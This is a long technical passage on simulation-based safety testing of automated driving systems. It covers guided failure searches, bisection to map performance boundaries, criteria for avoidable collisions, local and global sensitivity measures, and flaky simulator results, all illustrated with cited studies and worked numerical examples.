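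Kidd and Spivey used no statistical tests, because they had only three cars, which behaved very differently. Most of their averages come from about four runs each. The Honda's jump from 9 to 95 per cent is hard to dismiss as chance, but its fall from 95 to 62 per cent between 10 and 20 lux could be partly chance. The averages also combine the two crossing directions, so they can't show whether direction matters.

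A two-way covering array would have needed 12 conditions per car instead of 24, one for each pair of light level and outfit, with the direction alternated among them. Because it would have included the strips at every light level, it would very probably have revealed the two cars that did not respond to them. But with only one direction tested for each pair, an unusual result such as the Honda's 95 per cent could have been due to the direction, the combination of clothing and lighting, or all three together.

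A later test by the American Automobile Association (AAA) also found that the effect of clothing varies between cars. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, four vehicles approached a crossing pedestrian at 25 mph (40 km/h), and at night the high-visibility clothing worn by roadside workers had effects ranging from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Brighter clothing therefore does not always make a pedestrian easier to detect, and a tester who assumes that it does may leave out combinations in which a car fails.

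## Searching for failing combinations and locating the performance boundary

Covering arrays and factorial designs miss failures that occur between their fixed values. A finer grid would catch these failures, but the number of tests soon becomes impractical. A tester can instead use the results so far to choose the next combination.

### Why grids and random sampling miss small regions

Suppose a car fails only when its speed, the road's friction and the light level each lie within a particular 5 per cent of their range. A uniformly random run lands in that region with probability

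0.05³ = 0.000125,

or once in 8,000 runs. The chance of at least one hit in n runs is 1 − (1 − 0.000125)ⁿ, which reaches 95 per cent at about 24,000 runs. At one minute each, they would take almost 17 days.

A fine enough grid is sure to hit the failing region. With three parameters, dividing each range into 20 equal slices and testing the middle of every slice is fine enough, and takes 20³ = 8,000 runs. Ten slices take only 1,000 runs, but the tested values are then 10 per cent of the range apart, so the region can lie between them and every run may pass. With six parameters, the 20-slice grid takes 64 million runs.

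### Guided search step by step

The tester first chooses an objective, a number that the search minimizes or maximizes. The safety margin is a natural choice, because a run that passes by only 2 m can help the tester decide where to look next.

The search then needs some starting runs. In *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025) tested a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower vehicle on a simulated two-lane highway. They varied the two vehicles' speeds and the initial gap between them, and started with 15 runs, five per parameter. They chose these runs by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into 15 slices and uses each slice once, so the runs are spread across the whole range.

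Next, the search fits a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute approximation that predicts the objective for untested combinations. A common choice is a Gaussian process, which gives each prediction as a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Near a completed run, the mean is close to the measured value and σ is small, but σ becomes large far from any run. Bayesian optimization is a search that uses such a model to pick each new run.

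An acquisition rule turns the predictions into a choice. Suppose the lowest margin so far is 2 m, and there are two candidates for the next run:

| Candidate | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance of a margin below 2 m | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, close to the lowest run | 1.9 m | 0.2 m | 69% | Almost 0 |
| B, in an untested area | 6 m | 4 m | 16% | 7% |

The probability of improvement rule picks A, which will probably lower the record by a few centimetres, although B is much more likely to reveal a collision. Thompson sampling draws one random function from the model and runs the test at that function's lowest point. It would choose B over A about 15 per cent of the time, so it keeps exploring.

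After each run, the search refits the model and chooses what to test next, until it meets a stopping rule. Awasthi and colleagues stopped once they had an example of each known kind of failure, which they could do only because they had already run a full grid. In a real programme, nobody knows how many kinds there are, so the search usually stops when the budget runs out. Finding no failure by then doesn't prove that none exists.

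Their grid had 1,331 combinations, and the planner failed in 108 of them, either because the car left the road or because the planner found no valid path at the start. Guided search typically found an example of each failure in fewer than 100 runs. But failures made up about 8 per cent of the grid, split almost evenly between the two kinds. If that is their true share of the parameter space, random sampling would find both kinds in about 37 runs on average. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) also compares its method with a full grid, and reports a more than tenfold reduction from 3,375 runs. An assessor should also ask for a comparison with random sampling, because almost any method looks efficient beside a full grid when failures are common.

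### Where searches get stuck

When Awasthi and colleagues used probability of improvement with the car's sideways displacement as the objective, five of ten searches missed one of the two kinds of failure. This was partly because the rule favors candidates like A, so after finding one failure, the search stayed close to it. The objective also hid failures in which the planner found no valid path. The simulator recorded no movement in these cases, so the displacement stayed at its starting value of 1.75 m, well below the 3.5 m that counted as leaving the road, and the failures were indistinguishable from uneventful drives in the surrogate model.

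Thompson sampling found both kinds of failure in all ten searches. With six parameters, however, one such search took 472 runs to find the kind that the objective hid. Alternating between displacement and the planner's error status made the searches faster and more consistent.

Evolutionary search needs no surrogate. It runs a population of perhaps 20 scenarios, selects mainly those with the lowest margins, combines values from pairs of them, changes some values slightly and runs the new scenarios. It handles categorical variables and abrupt changes more easily than a Gaussian process does, but it usually needs more runs, and the population tends to converge on one group of failures.

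Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) report in *Teach-to-Crash* that PAFOT, an earlier genetic search, kept finding failures close to ones it had already found when they used it to test the CARLA simulator's built-in autopilot. They suspect that in a few searches it settled on placing another vehicle right beside the car, which produced a burst of almost instant collisions.

Their own method uses one language model to propose scenarios and a second to redirect the search when it stalls. After each batch, they compare the collision rate and the time to collision over the last ten runs with their values when both last improved. If either measure is short of its target and has not improved, the second model suggests a new strategy. This rule detects when the search stops finding collisions, but not when it keeps finding the same one, because a collision rate above the 90 per cent target always counts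 as progress.

Reinforcement learning is suited to finding failures that depend on a sequence of actions. An agent controls another road user during the run, receives a reward for bringing the car closer to failure, and learns which actions do this. In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues repeated an experiment in which this approach had outperformed random testing of TransFuser, a learned driving system, in the CARLA simulator. The original experiment had detected collisions less reliably in the random runs. When collisions were detected equally reliably for both methods, they found no significant difference between the two in 20 four-hour repetitions on each of three routes.

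Giamattei and colleagues then gave a more capable agent the single goal of making TransFuser collide with the vehicle in front. The agent caused about twice as many collisions as random actions did on two routes, but fewer than random actions on the third, which had an early left turn. It earned a small reward at every step for reducing the distance between the vehicles and a very large one for a collision. On the left turn, it learned to keep that distance small without causing collisions.

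All these methods depend on an objective that changes gradually on the way to a failure. Suppose the margin is 15 m everywhere except in the small region from the opening calculation, where the planner picks the wrong manoeuvre and the margin drops to −5 m. Every run outside the region gives the same value, so the results give no indication of where the region is. A Gaussian process would predict 15 m inside the region too, with less uncertainty as passing runs accumulate around it. Guided search would then need roughly as many runs as a fine grid or random sampling to find the failure.

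The best remedy is to measure something that changes before the outcome does. For example, rain lowers the hypothetical detector's score even when the car still brakes as usual. A search for low scores can therefore use these changes as a guide even where the margin stays the same. This approach requires access to the system's internal signals, which an outside assessor may not have.

### Mapping the boundary

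The worst case is often uninformative because the tester could have predicted it. For the invented car, a search for the lowest margin would end at the highest speed on the most slippery road on the darkest night. The performance boundary is more useful because it shows how far conditions can worsen before the car fails, and which combinations of moderate values are enough to make it fail.

To map the boundary, a search should run the combinations whose result is hardest to predict. If the surrogate predicts a margin of μ with standard deviation σ, the probability that it is wrong about pass or fail is

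Φ(−|μ|/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A predicted margin of 1 m with a standard deviation of 2 m has a 31 per cent chance of being on the wrong side of zero. A predicted margin of −10 m with a standard deviation of 3 m has almost no chance. A search for the worst case would run the second combination, and a search for the boundary would run the first. *An Active Learning Reliability Method for Systems with Partially Defined Performance Functions* (2022) extends this rule to measures that exist only for some runs, as with the planner that sometimes produced no movement. Its tests used artificial functions, not a driving system.

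Bisection is simpler and needs no model. The tester takes one passing and one failing run, tests the point halfway between them, and replaces whichever end had the same result. For the invented car by day, let the passing run be at 40 km/h with a friction coefficient of 0.80 and the failing run at 80 km/h with 0.40. Both parameters then change together:

| Run | Speed | Friction | Margin | Boundary lies between |
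|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 km/h | 0.60 | 18.1 m | 60 and 80 km/h |
| 2 | 70 km/h | 0.50 | 1.7 m | 70 and 80 km/h |
| 3 | 75 km/h | 0.45 | −9.6 m | 70 and 75 km/h |
| 4 | 72.5 km/h | 0.475 | −3.6 m | 70 and 72.5 km/h |
| 5 | 71.25 km/h | 0.4875 | −0.8 m | 70 and 71.25 km/h |

Five runs have narrowed the speed range containing the boundary from 40 km/h wide to 1.25 km/h wide. Linear interpolation between the margins at 70 and 71.25 km/h gives a margin of zero at about 70.8 km/h, where friction is about 0.49.

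Bisection along one parameter gives one point on the boundary. To map a boundary in three parameters, the tester could repeat the bisection for each combination of ten values of the other two parameters. Each of these 100 bisections takes seven runs, including the two end points, for a total of 700 runs. A grid with the same resolution would need 3,300.

Bisection can go wrong if results vary between identical runs. If run 1 had failed by chance, the search would have continued below 60 km/h, where every further run would pass, and ended with a boundary between 58.75 and 60 km/h. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran the same CARLA scenario five times with the same random seed and got two different outcomes. They therefore repeat each setting and, where the results are mixed, fit a curve to the share of passes. They report the boundary as the point where the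 curve crosses one half, with an interval.

They applied this to seven research driving systems. In one series, the gap between two parked cars narrowed from 3.64 m to zero, while the system's own car was 1.84 m wide. TFv6 passed cleanly half of the time at 2.84 m, with an interval from 2.59 to 3.14 m. SimLingo needed 3.38 m, but it tried to drive through at every width, even when the gap was closed. The width at which a system stops succeeding is therefore a separate boundary from the width at which it stops trying, and between the two it attempts gaps it can't pass through cleanly.

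SimLingo needed a gap of only 2.44 m between a vending machine and street barriers. The gap width at its performance boundary therefore depends on what forms the gap, just as a single-factor limit depends on its baseline.

Bisection also assumes that the result changes only once along the line. In another series, a vending machine and two bins stood progressively further into the road. TFv6 often would not pass when they barely intruded, and passed cleanly in every run only when they intruded most. Deeper intrusion was therefore not always harder for this system, so testers should try a few runs spread along the line before bisecting.

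### Two searches from 2026

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) combined reinforcement learning with genetic search to test two learned controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one other vehicle. In the first 3,000 of 4,000 test runs, an agent learned to drive the other vehicle so that the controller crashed. In the last 1,000, a genetic search replayed the agent's successful moves from different starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds, while the controller responded anew in each run.

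Across at least ten runs of each experiment, Dynasto found 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than the same kind of reinforcement learning given the whole budget. Genetic search alone outperformed both random actions and an earlier learning method that rewarded every collision equally. The agent had trained with a narrow range of starting conditions, which may be why varying them revealed so many more failures.

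The controllers received the exact positions and speeds of both vehicles in a two-dimensional simulator, so no failure could involve rain, darkness or poor detection. The result is good evidence for searching starting conditions and behaviour together, but it doesn't show how well the method would find failures caused by combinations that include weather.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) tested systems closer to those on the road. Autoware Mini, a complete automated driving system, had to brake for a crossing pedestrian and respond to a vehicle cutting in. FrenetiX, a motion planner, had to change lanes on a highway. In the pedestrian test, the search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. A run failed if the car was still moving within 1 m of the pedestrian.

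Their method saves time by using two simulators. A classifier predicts whether a fast, simple simulator will give the same verdict as a slow, detailed one, and the search uses the slow one when agreement is doubtful. The table gives the average number of failures per search that the detailed simulator confirmed, over six searches:

| Scenario and search time | Simple simulator only | Detailed simulator only | With a surrogate model | SimFusion |
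|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

The simple simulator ran the most tests in the pedestrian scenario but found the fewest failures in every scenario. It gave Autoware Mini perfect information about obstacles, so it could not reproduce detection errors. SimFusion reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of pedestrian runs that had passed in the simple simulator and repeated them in the detailed one, where 20 per cent failed.

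All four methods used the same evolutionary search, so the study doesn't show how much that search improves on random sampling. Failures were also common, with about a fifth of the runs in the detailed simulator failing in the pedestrian scenario. Neither this study nor *Dynasto* shows that guided search would find a region that random sampling hits once in 8,000 runs.

### Collisions nobody could have avoided

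A collision reveals a weakness only if the system could have avoided it. A search that rewards every collision may simply learn to ram the car. *AuthSim* (2025) reports that 94.1 per cent of its 287 collisions met its own test of usefulness, compared with 76.6 per cent for another method.

Humeniuk and colleagues discard a collision if the other vehicle cut in or braked too close to the car, or accelerated into it from behind. When one vehicle follows another, their minimum safe distance is

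d = (v_f² − v_l²)/(2a) + v_f × τ + 5 m,

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, a is a braking deceleration of 5 m/s² and τ is a reaction time of 0.2 s. If the car is travelling at 25 m/s and another vehicle cuts in at 20 m/s, d is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 m. A collision after a cut-in at 35 m is valid, and one after a cut-in at 30 m is not.

Which failures count as valid depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. A human driver who reacted in 1 s, rather than the machine's 0.2 s, would need another 20 m, so a person would probably have failed in some of the same cases. It may be right to hold the machine to its own reaction time, but the tester should state that assumption.

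Ghazal and colleagues use a different test, which counts a collision as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had either 5 m of free space to one side or more than v²/(2 × 6.5) + 1.5 m of clear road ahead. By this test, only about 31 per cent of PAFOT's collisions were avoidable. For their own method, the share was 40 per cent with the car's speed set to 60 mph (97 km/h) and 80 per cent at 48 mph (77 km/h).

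Their two-second window may explain part of that difference. A car approaching a stopped vehicle at a steady 60 mph is 54 m away two seconds before impact, but by the formula it needs 57 m to stop. If it also has no room to steer around the vehicle, the collision counts as unavoidable, even if the vehicle was visible from 200 m. At 48 mph, the car is 43 m away and needs only 37 m to stop, so the same collision counts as avoidable. Ghazal and colleagues describe the test as weak evidence that a scenario exposes a correctable fault.

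A search can also look for cases in which the automated car fails although it could physically have avoided the collision, as *ScenePilot* (2026) does. In two types of scenario, searching for both failure and avoidability covered about twice as much of this range of cases as using the better of the two conditions alone.

### Grouping duplicates into failure modes

A long list of failures may contain many versions of one problem. Humeniuk and colleagues first removed near-duplicates by comparing the vehicles' relative positions and speeds in the last eight steps before each collision. They then described each remaining run as a sequence of events, such as "the other vehicle cuts in, brakes, collision", and counted how many insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn one sequence into another. Grouping the most similar sequences reduced about 200 failures per controller to about 12 failure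 modes, including one in which the controller failed to brake for a slowing vehicle ahead and another in which it changed lanes into a vehicle beside it.

The number of modes depends on how finely the tester divides them. Ghazal and colleagues report about 404 distinct failure groups per search, from about 450 scenarios. In their scheme, changing another vehicle's target speed from 29 to 31 mph in one ten-second segment is enough to create a new group. Their 404 groups therefore can't be compared with Dynasto's 12 modes.

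Counting failures without grouping them can favour a search method that finds many similar failures over one that finds more kinds. In the pedestrian scenario in *SimFusion*, the search with a surrogate model found twice as many failures as the search that used only the detailed simulator, but its failures covered only 11 per cent of the known groups, compared with 60 per cent for the other search. The surrogate search had stayed in one part of the parameter space where the car failed.

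### Whether search finds only contrived cases

Critics can fairly object that a search will find some bizarre combination that defeats any system, and that such a case reveals little about ordinary driving. PAFOT's instant collisions support this objection. Validity rules remove collisions that no driver could have avoided, but the avoidable ones that remain can still be very unlikely.

Unusual behaviour by another vehicle in a test can still reveal a weakness that matters in ordinary traffic. In the experiments by Giamattei and colleagues, the agent often steered the vehicle ahead into an obstacle, where it stopped with its rear in TransFuser's lane. Real drivers seldom do this on purpose, but cars do break down or stop partly in a lane, and TransFuser failed to avoid a vehicle stopped in that position.

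A tester can also make the search prefer likely combinations. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) uses tests that need few resources, such as simulations, to predict which scenarios will make the real target system fail, and favours scenarios that are both realistic and different from one another. In tasks that included driving, the method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods. The share of failures in a search doesn't measure how often they would occur on the road, because the search deliberately oversamples them.

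Bisection between the strange failure and the baseline also helps show how remote the failure is. If the car passes until conditions nearly match those of the failure, the case may be as remote as it looks. If the car starts to fail close to the baseline, the strange failure is the far end of a region that extends into everyday driving.

Some apparent failures are only chance or a fault of the simulator. Suppose 1,000 scenarios all have an average margin of 3 m, and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 m. If each is run once, about one run will end in a collision, and a search for the lowest margin will report that combination as critical although it is no worse than the other 999. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) cites evidence that such variation affects randomised searches of driving systems. The tester should therefore rerun each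 reported failure several times, preferably in a second simulator too. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) builds this check into the search by giving each simulator its own objective, so the search favours failures that occur in all of them.

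## Measuring how strongly the response changes

To find out whether the margin shrinks gradually or drops all at once as conditions approach a failure, the tester picks one concrete scenario, makes small changes to it, and compares each change in the margin with the perturbation that caused it. The tester can't learn this from a list of failures, even after a search has found a failing combination and bisection has located the boundary near it.

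### Choosing a point and the size of the perturbation

The starting point can be the baseline, a common driving situation or a combination that a search has found. The measured sensitivity holds only near that point, so testing one point is rarely enough. It also holds only for the chosen parameters, since de Gelder and Op den Camp found that describing the same cut-in differently can change its outcome.

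Measurement tolerance sets the smallest useful perturbation. If the tester can measure speed only to within 0.5 km/h, they cannot reliably distinguish runs at 60.0 and 60.4 km/h, and a large difference between the margins of those runs could not be reproduced. Natural variation usually gives a larger size. This is how much a parameter differs between encounters that most people would call identical, perhaps 2 km/h of speed or 0.05 of friction on the same dry road. The tester should fix the sizes before the first run, because choosing them afterwards can make almost any system look robust.

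The tester then runs the starting point several times, moves one parameter up and down by its perturbation size, repeats each of those runs, and finally changes several parameters together. The joint changes matter even when every perturbation is small. On a dry road at night, the invented car from the braking example stops 4 m short of the pedestrian from 60 km/h:

| Change from the starting point | Margin |
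|---|---|
| None | 4.0 m |
| Speed of 62 km/h | 2.5 m |
| Friction of 0.75 instead of 0.80 | 2.8 m |
| Reaction time of 0.6 s instead of 0.5 s | 2.3 m |
| All three | −0.5 m |

Each change alone leaves more than 2 m, but the three together cause a collision.

Three parameters that can each go up or down have eight joint combinations, which are easy to test. Ten have 1,024, so the tester needs a fractional design or a random selection. Saltelli (2016) calculates that changing ten factors one at a time leaves 99.75 per cent of the possible combinations unexplored. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* explains this geometrically. All the one-at-a-time points lie inside the largest ball that fits in the box formed by the ranges. With three parameters, that ball fills 52 per cent of the box, but with ten, only 0.25 per cent.

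### Putting unlike units on one scale

For the invented car, the margin falls by 0.73 m for each extra km/h, rises by 22 m for each extra unit of friction, and falls by 16.7 m for each extra second of reaction time. The figure for friction is 30 times the figure for speed only because a whole unit of friction is more than the difference between ice and dry asphalt.

The usual remedy is to divide each change by the perturbation size sᵢ of its parameter:

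zᵢ = (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)/sᵢ.

A value of 1 then means one typical change, whatever the unit. With the sizes in the table, one typical change shifts the response by about 1.5 m for speed, 1.1 m for friction and 1.7 m for reaction time, so the three matter about equally. If friction naturally varied by 0.10 instead of 0.05, its effect would be 2.2 m and it would rank first. Readers therefore need the list of sizes to interpret a ranking of parameters.

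For joint changes, the tester also needs a single distance. Taking the largest |zᵢ| gives the three-way change in the table a distance of 1. The Euclidean distance, √(z₁² + z₂² + z₃²), gives it 1.7, so a tester who stayed within a Euclidean radius of 1 would not have tried it. The largest |zᵢ| is the safer choice when all the parameters can be at their worst at once. Neither distance works for categories such as clothing, because there is no natural scale from a black coat to a reflective jacket, so it is better to report each change of category separately.

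### A smooth decline and a jump

On the dry road at night, the invented car loses its remaining 4 m gradually, and it needs about 5 km/h more speed to do so. Suppose a second car is identical except that at 62 km/h or more, its detector at first misses the pedestrian. It then detects the pedestrian 15 m later, after almost 0.9 s:

| Speed | Margin of the smooth car | Margin of the car with a jump |
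|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 4.0 m | 4.0 m |
| 61 km/h | 3.2 m | 3.2 m |
| 62 km/h | 2.5 m | −12.5 m |
| 63 km/h | 1.7 m | −13.3 m |
| 65 km/h | 0.2 m | −14.8 m |
| 66 km/h | −0.6 m | −15.6 m |

Both cars go from a pass to a failure within 1 km/h, so a record of passes and failures would show the same kind of change for each. Between 65 and 66 km/h, the smooth car's margin shrinks by only 0.8 m, about as much as for any other 1 km/h increase. It fails because it had almost no margin left, and it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h. The second car's margin shrinks by 15.7 m between 61 and 62 km/h, and the car hits the pedestrian at about 50 km/h. Seeing that the second car's response is non-robust requires comparing the margins just before and just after the change from pass to failure.

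A steep but smooth decline can look like a jump if the steps are coarse. The tester halves the step to tell them apart. Between 61.5 and 62 km/h, the car with the smooth decline loses half as much as it did over the full 1 km/h, while the second car still loses 15.4 m. If the drop remains when the step is as small as the measurement tolerance, the tester can treat it as a jump for practical purposes.

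### Four measures of local sensitivity

Testers can summarise the behaviour around a point x in several ways:

- The slope is the change in margin per unit of change in a parameter, measured over a small step in each direction.
- The largest change within a radius r is the maximum of |m(x′) − m(x)| over all points x′ at a distance of r or less.
- The flip share is the proportion of tested neighbours within r whose pass or fail result differs from that of x.
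- The smallest failing perturbation is the shortest distance from x, if x passes, to a point with m(x′) < 0.

The table applies them to the two cars, with steps of 1 km/h and a radius of 3 km/h, and adds the smooth car at a higher starting speed:

| Measure | Smooth car, from 60 km/h | Car with a jump, from 60 km/h | Smooth car, from 65 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.7 m per km/h | −0.7 m per km/h | −0.8 m per km/h |
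| Largest change | 2.2 m | 17.2 m | 2.4 m |
| Flip share | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Smallest failing increase | 5.3 km/h | 2 km/h | 0.3 km/h |

At 60 km/h, both cars have the same slope, because the small step used to measure it doesn't reach the jump. The smooth car at 65 km/h scores worse than the car with the jump on the flip share and the smallest failing increase because it is closer to failing, although its response is in proportion to the change in conditions. The largest change is the only one of these measures that detects the jump.

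The largest change measures how abruptly the margin can change, and the smallest failing perturbation measures how small a change in conditions can cause a collision. They are useful together because a car can do badly on the first measure without colliding under any nearby conditions, like the earlier car whose margin drops from 8 m to 2 m at a certain level of darkness.

Both measures depend on which neighbours are tested. Sampling can underestimate the largest change and overestimate the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, but never the reverse. If 20 random neighbours all pass, up to 14 per cent of the neighbourhood could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence. The guided searches from the previous section can also help if they are restricted to a small radius and use the change in margin as the objective.

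The same calculations work for other outcomes, such as when braking starts or the hardest deceleration during the run. These can reveal a lapse that doesn't show in the final margin because later braking made up for it.

### Sensitivity across the whole range

A local sensitivity measure can miss an interaction completely. Suppose an outcome depends on two parameters as y = x₁ × x₂, and both vary independently around an average of zero. If x₂ stays at zero, changing x₁ has no effect, and vice versa. One-at-a-time tests around zero would make both parameters look irrelevant, although together they determine y entirely.

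Global measures avoid this by varying everything at once. The best-known ones are the Sobol indices, which divide the variance of the outcome Y among the parameters. The first-order index is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

To calculate it, the tester holds parameter i at one value, averages the outcome over all values of the others, and measures how much that average moves as parameter i changes. The total index is

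S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all parameters except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

Here the tester varies only parameter i, measures how much the outcome varies, and averages the result over the settings of the other parameters. The difference between the two indices is the part of the variance due to interactions involving parameter i. As *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) states, the indices are equal only if the parameter's effect adds to the effects of the others.

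If y = x₁ × x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean zero, the average of y is zero at any fixed value of either input, so both first-order indices are 0. All the variance comes from the interaction, and each total index includes all of it. Both total indices are therefore 1, which shows why total indices can add up to more than 1.

The indices also depend on where the ranges lie, even when the formula for y stays the same. If x₁ varies around 2 instead of zero, and both parameters have a variance of 1, the first-order index of x₂ rises to 0.8 and only a fifth of the variance comes from the interaction.

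The *Safety integrity framework* contains a driving example of the same problem, with simulated data. A team wants to know what affects the distance at which a sensor detects an object that intrudes into the lane. It gives four parameters a low value, coded −1, and a high value, coded +1. They are the object's offset (x₁), its angle (x₂), the car's speed (x₃) and rain (x₄). The simulated truth, unknown to the team, is

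y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + noise.

At low speed (x₃ = −1), the two terms that contain the angle cancel out, so the angle has no effect. At high speed they add up, and the effect is large. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* first changes one parameter at a time from the low values, with 20 runs at each of five settings, and concludes from these 100 runs that only offset and speed matter. It then uses a factorial design, running all 16 combinations six times each. These 96 runs reveal the effect of the angle and its interaction with speed. The confidence intervals are also about a third narrower, because the factorial design compares 48 runs with 48 for every effect, instead of 20 with 20.

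Leaving out the noise, the Sobol indices for this example are:

| Parameter | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Angle | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Speed | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Rain | 0 | 0 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.78, and the remaining 0.22 is the interaction between angle and speed. The gaps in the table show that these two parameters interact with something. With more parameters, the tester would also need indices for pairs of parameters to find out which ones interact.

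Estimating the indices with the common sampling scheme takes N(d + 2) runs, where d is the number of parameters and N is a sample size the tester chooses. *Sensitivity-driven Adaptive Contention Window Optimization for IEEE 802.11 based V2I Networks* (2026), a study of wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, uses N = 8,192, but its model consists of formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly. With the same N, a driving simulation with seven parameters would need 73,728 runs, or 51 days at one minute each. Testers can reduce this by using a smaller N or by calculating the indices from a surrogate model, if the surrogate is accurate.

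Variance also gives little weight to rare events, which is a more serious weakness for safety work. Suppose a car's margin has a standard deviation of 8 m, and a jump removes 15 m in one run in a thousand. The jump adds about 0.2 m² to a variance of 64 m², or 0.4 per cent. A parameter that matters only because it causes this jump would have a total index close to zero, and the tester might drop it from the programme. Sobol indices help the tester decide which parameters deserve attention across the range, but the tester still needs local measurements to find jumps.

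*Interactions and computer experiments* also recommends combining scales. It compares methods that use infinitesimal changes, finite changes and whole ranges, and concludes that no single method can always identify how an interaction arises.

### A global analysis of emergency braking

In *Assessing safety functionalities in the design and validation of driving automation*, Coppola, D'Aniello and colleagues at the University of Naples (2023) carried out a global analysis of a simple automatic emergency braking system, a form of driver assistance. They simulated a car approaching a cyclist who crosses from behind an obstacle. The system had an ideal radar and braked at 6 m/s² once the time to collision fell to 1.5 s. The outcome was the distance between the stopped car and the expected point of impact, with negative values for a collision.

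The scenario came from Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety. Coppola and colleagues varied seven parameters in 4,000 runs chosen by Latin hypercube sampling. They treated the parameters as independent and every value within each parameter's range as equally likely.

Their outcome had a long tail of bad results, and variance can describe such lopsided distributions poorly. They therefore used a different index, called PAWN. For each parameter, they divided the range into 20 intervals, each with about 200 runs. They then compared the distribution of stopping distances in each interval with the distribution over all runs. The comparison uses the largest gap between the two cumulative curves. If 30 per cent of all runs ended in a collision but 80 per cent of those in one interval did, for example, the gap would be at least 0.5. The index is the median gap over the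 20 intervals:

| Parameter | Range | Median index |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle speed | 10 to 40 km/h | 0.365 |
| Car speed | 20 to 60 km/h | 0.320 |
| Road slope | −3.45° to 3.45° | 0.113 |
| Bicycle length | 1.4 to 2.0 m | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Bicycle width | 0.50 to 0.65 m | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Obstacle position, first coordinate | 0 to 10 m | Not distinguishable from chance |
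| Obstacle position, second coordinate | 2 to 20 m | Not distinguishable from chance |

To see how high the index could be by chance, they calculated it for a dummy parameter that had no effect on the simulation. Even a dummy gets an index above zero, because any 200 runs differ a little from the full set. This check is useful for any sensitivity index estimated from a limited sample. With fewer than 2,000 runs the indices were too high, and with very few runs the slope was hard to tell from the parameters that had no clear effect.

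Bicycle speed had more influence than car speed on stopping distance overall, but car speed ranked higher when Coppola and colleagues looked only at failures. Failures outnumbered successes above about 48 km/h for the car and 30 km/h for the bicycle. The PAWN index would detect x₁ in the example y = x₁ × x₂, because the spread of y depends on x₁ even though the average of y does not. But it gives one number per parameter, which doesn't separate the parameter's own effect from its interactions with other parameters.

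The system failed in 1,213 of the 4,000 runs, or 30 per cent. Coppola and colleagues also simulated 54 combinations based on Euro NCAP's values, and the system failed in 10 of them, or 19 per cent. The worst result was 6.8 m past the expected point of impact in the 4,000 runs and 2.7 m in the 54. Coppola and colleagues conclude that tests using the fixed values miss important failures.

That conclusion is sound for this simulated system, but the comparison is weak evidence about the sampling method. The 54 combinations kept the bicycle at 15 km/h, while the 4,000 runs went up to 40 km/h, where failures were most common. Much of the difference may therefore come from the wider range. The 30 per cent figure is also not an estimate of failures on the road, because cyclists at 40 km/h are no rarer in the sample than cyclists at 15 km/h. Coppola and colleagues warn that the width of a range affects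 the index and that ignoring correlations between parameters can distort the results.

### When identical runs give different results

All these measures assume that a change in the margin comes from the perturbation, but the margin may also change when the tester repeats an identical run. Software engineers call a test "flaky" if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when nothing has changed.

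Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, distinguish two kinds of variation between runs of the same test. A test is hard flaky if its pass or fail result changes between runs. Soft flakiness is the difference between the highest and lowest values of a continuous measure such as the margin, so a test can have high soft flakiness and still pass every time. They ran randomly generated tests ten times each in five set-ups, which combined the simulators CARLA and BeamNG with several driving systems. In four of the set-ups, they checked up to four requirements, such as staying in the lane and keeping a safe distance from other vehicles.

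In the more recent *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin also ran each test ten times. They used CARLA and a lighter simulator called MetaDrive, and counted a scenario as flaky if the number of violations of any requirement changed between runs, even if every run failed.

| Study | Simulator and driving system | Tests | Flaky tests |
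|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4 to 16%, depending on the requirement |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0 to 6% |
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser | 100 | 0 to 40% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, built-in driver | 1,000 | 22 to 74% |
| Amini and colleagues | BeamNG, lane keeping on an empty road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 44% |
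| Osikowicz and colleagues | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |

In another set-up, *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports 1 to 5 per cent. The rates vary too widely for a tester to use a published one. The studies also used different scenarios, driving systems and definitions, so their rates can't fairly rank the simulators.

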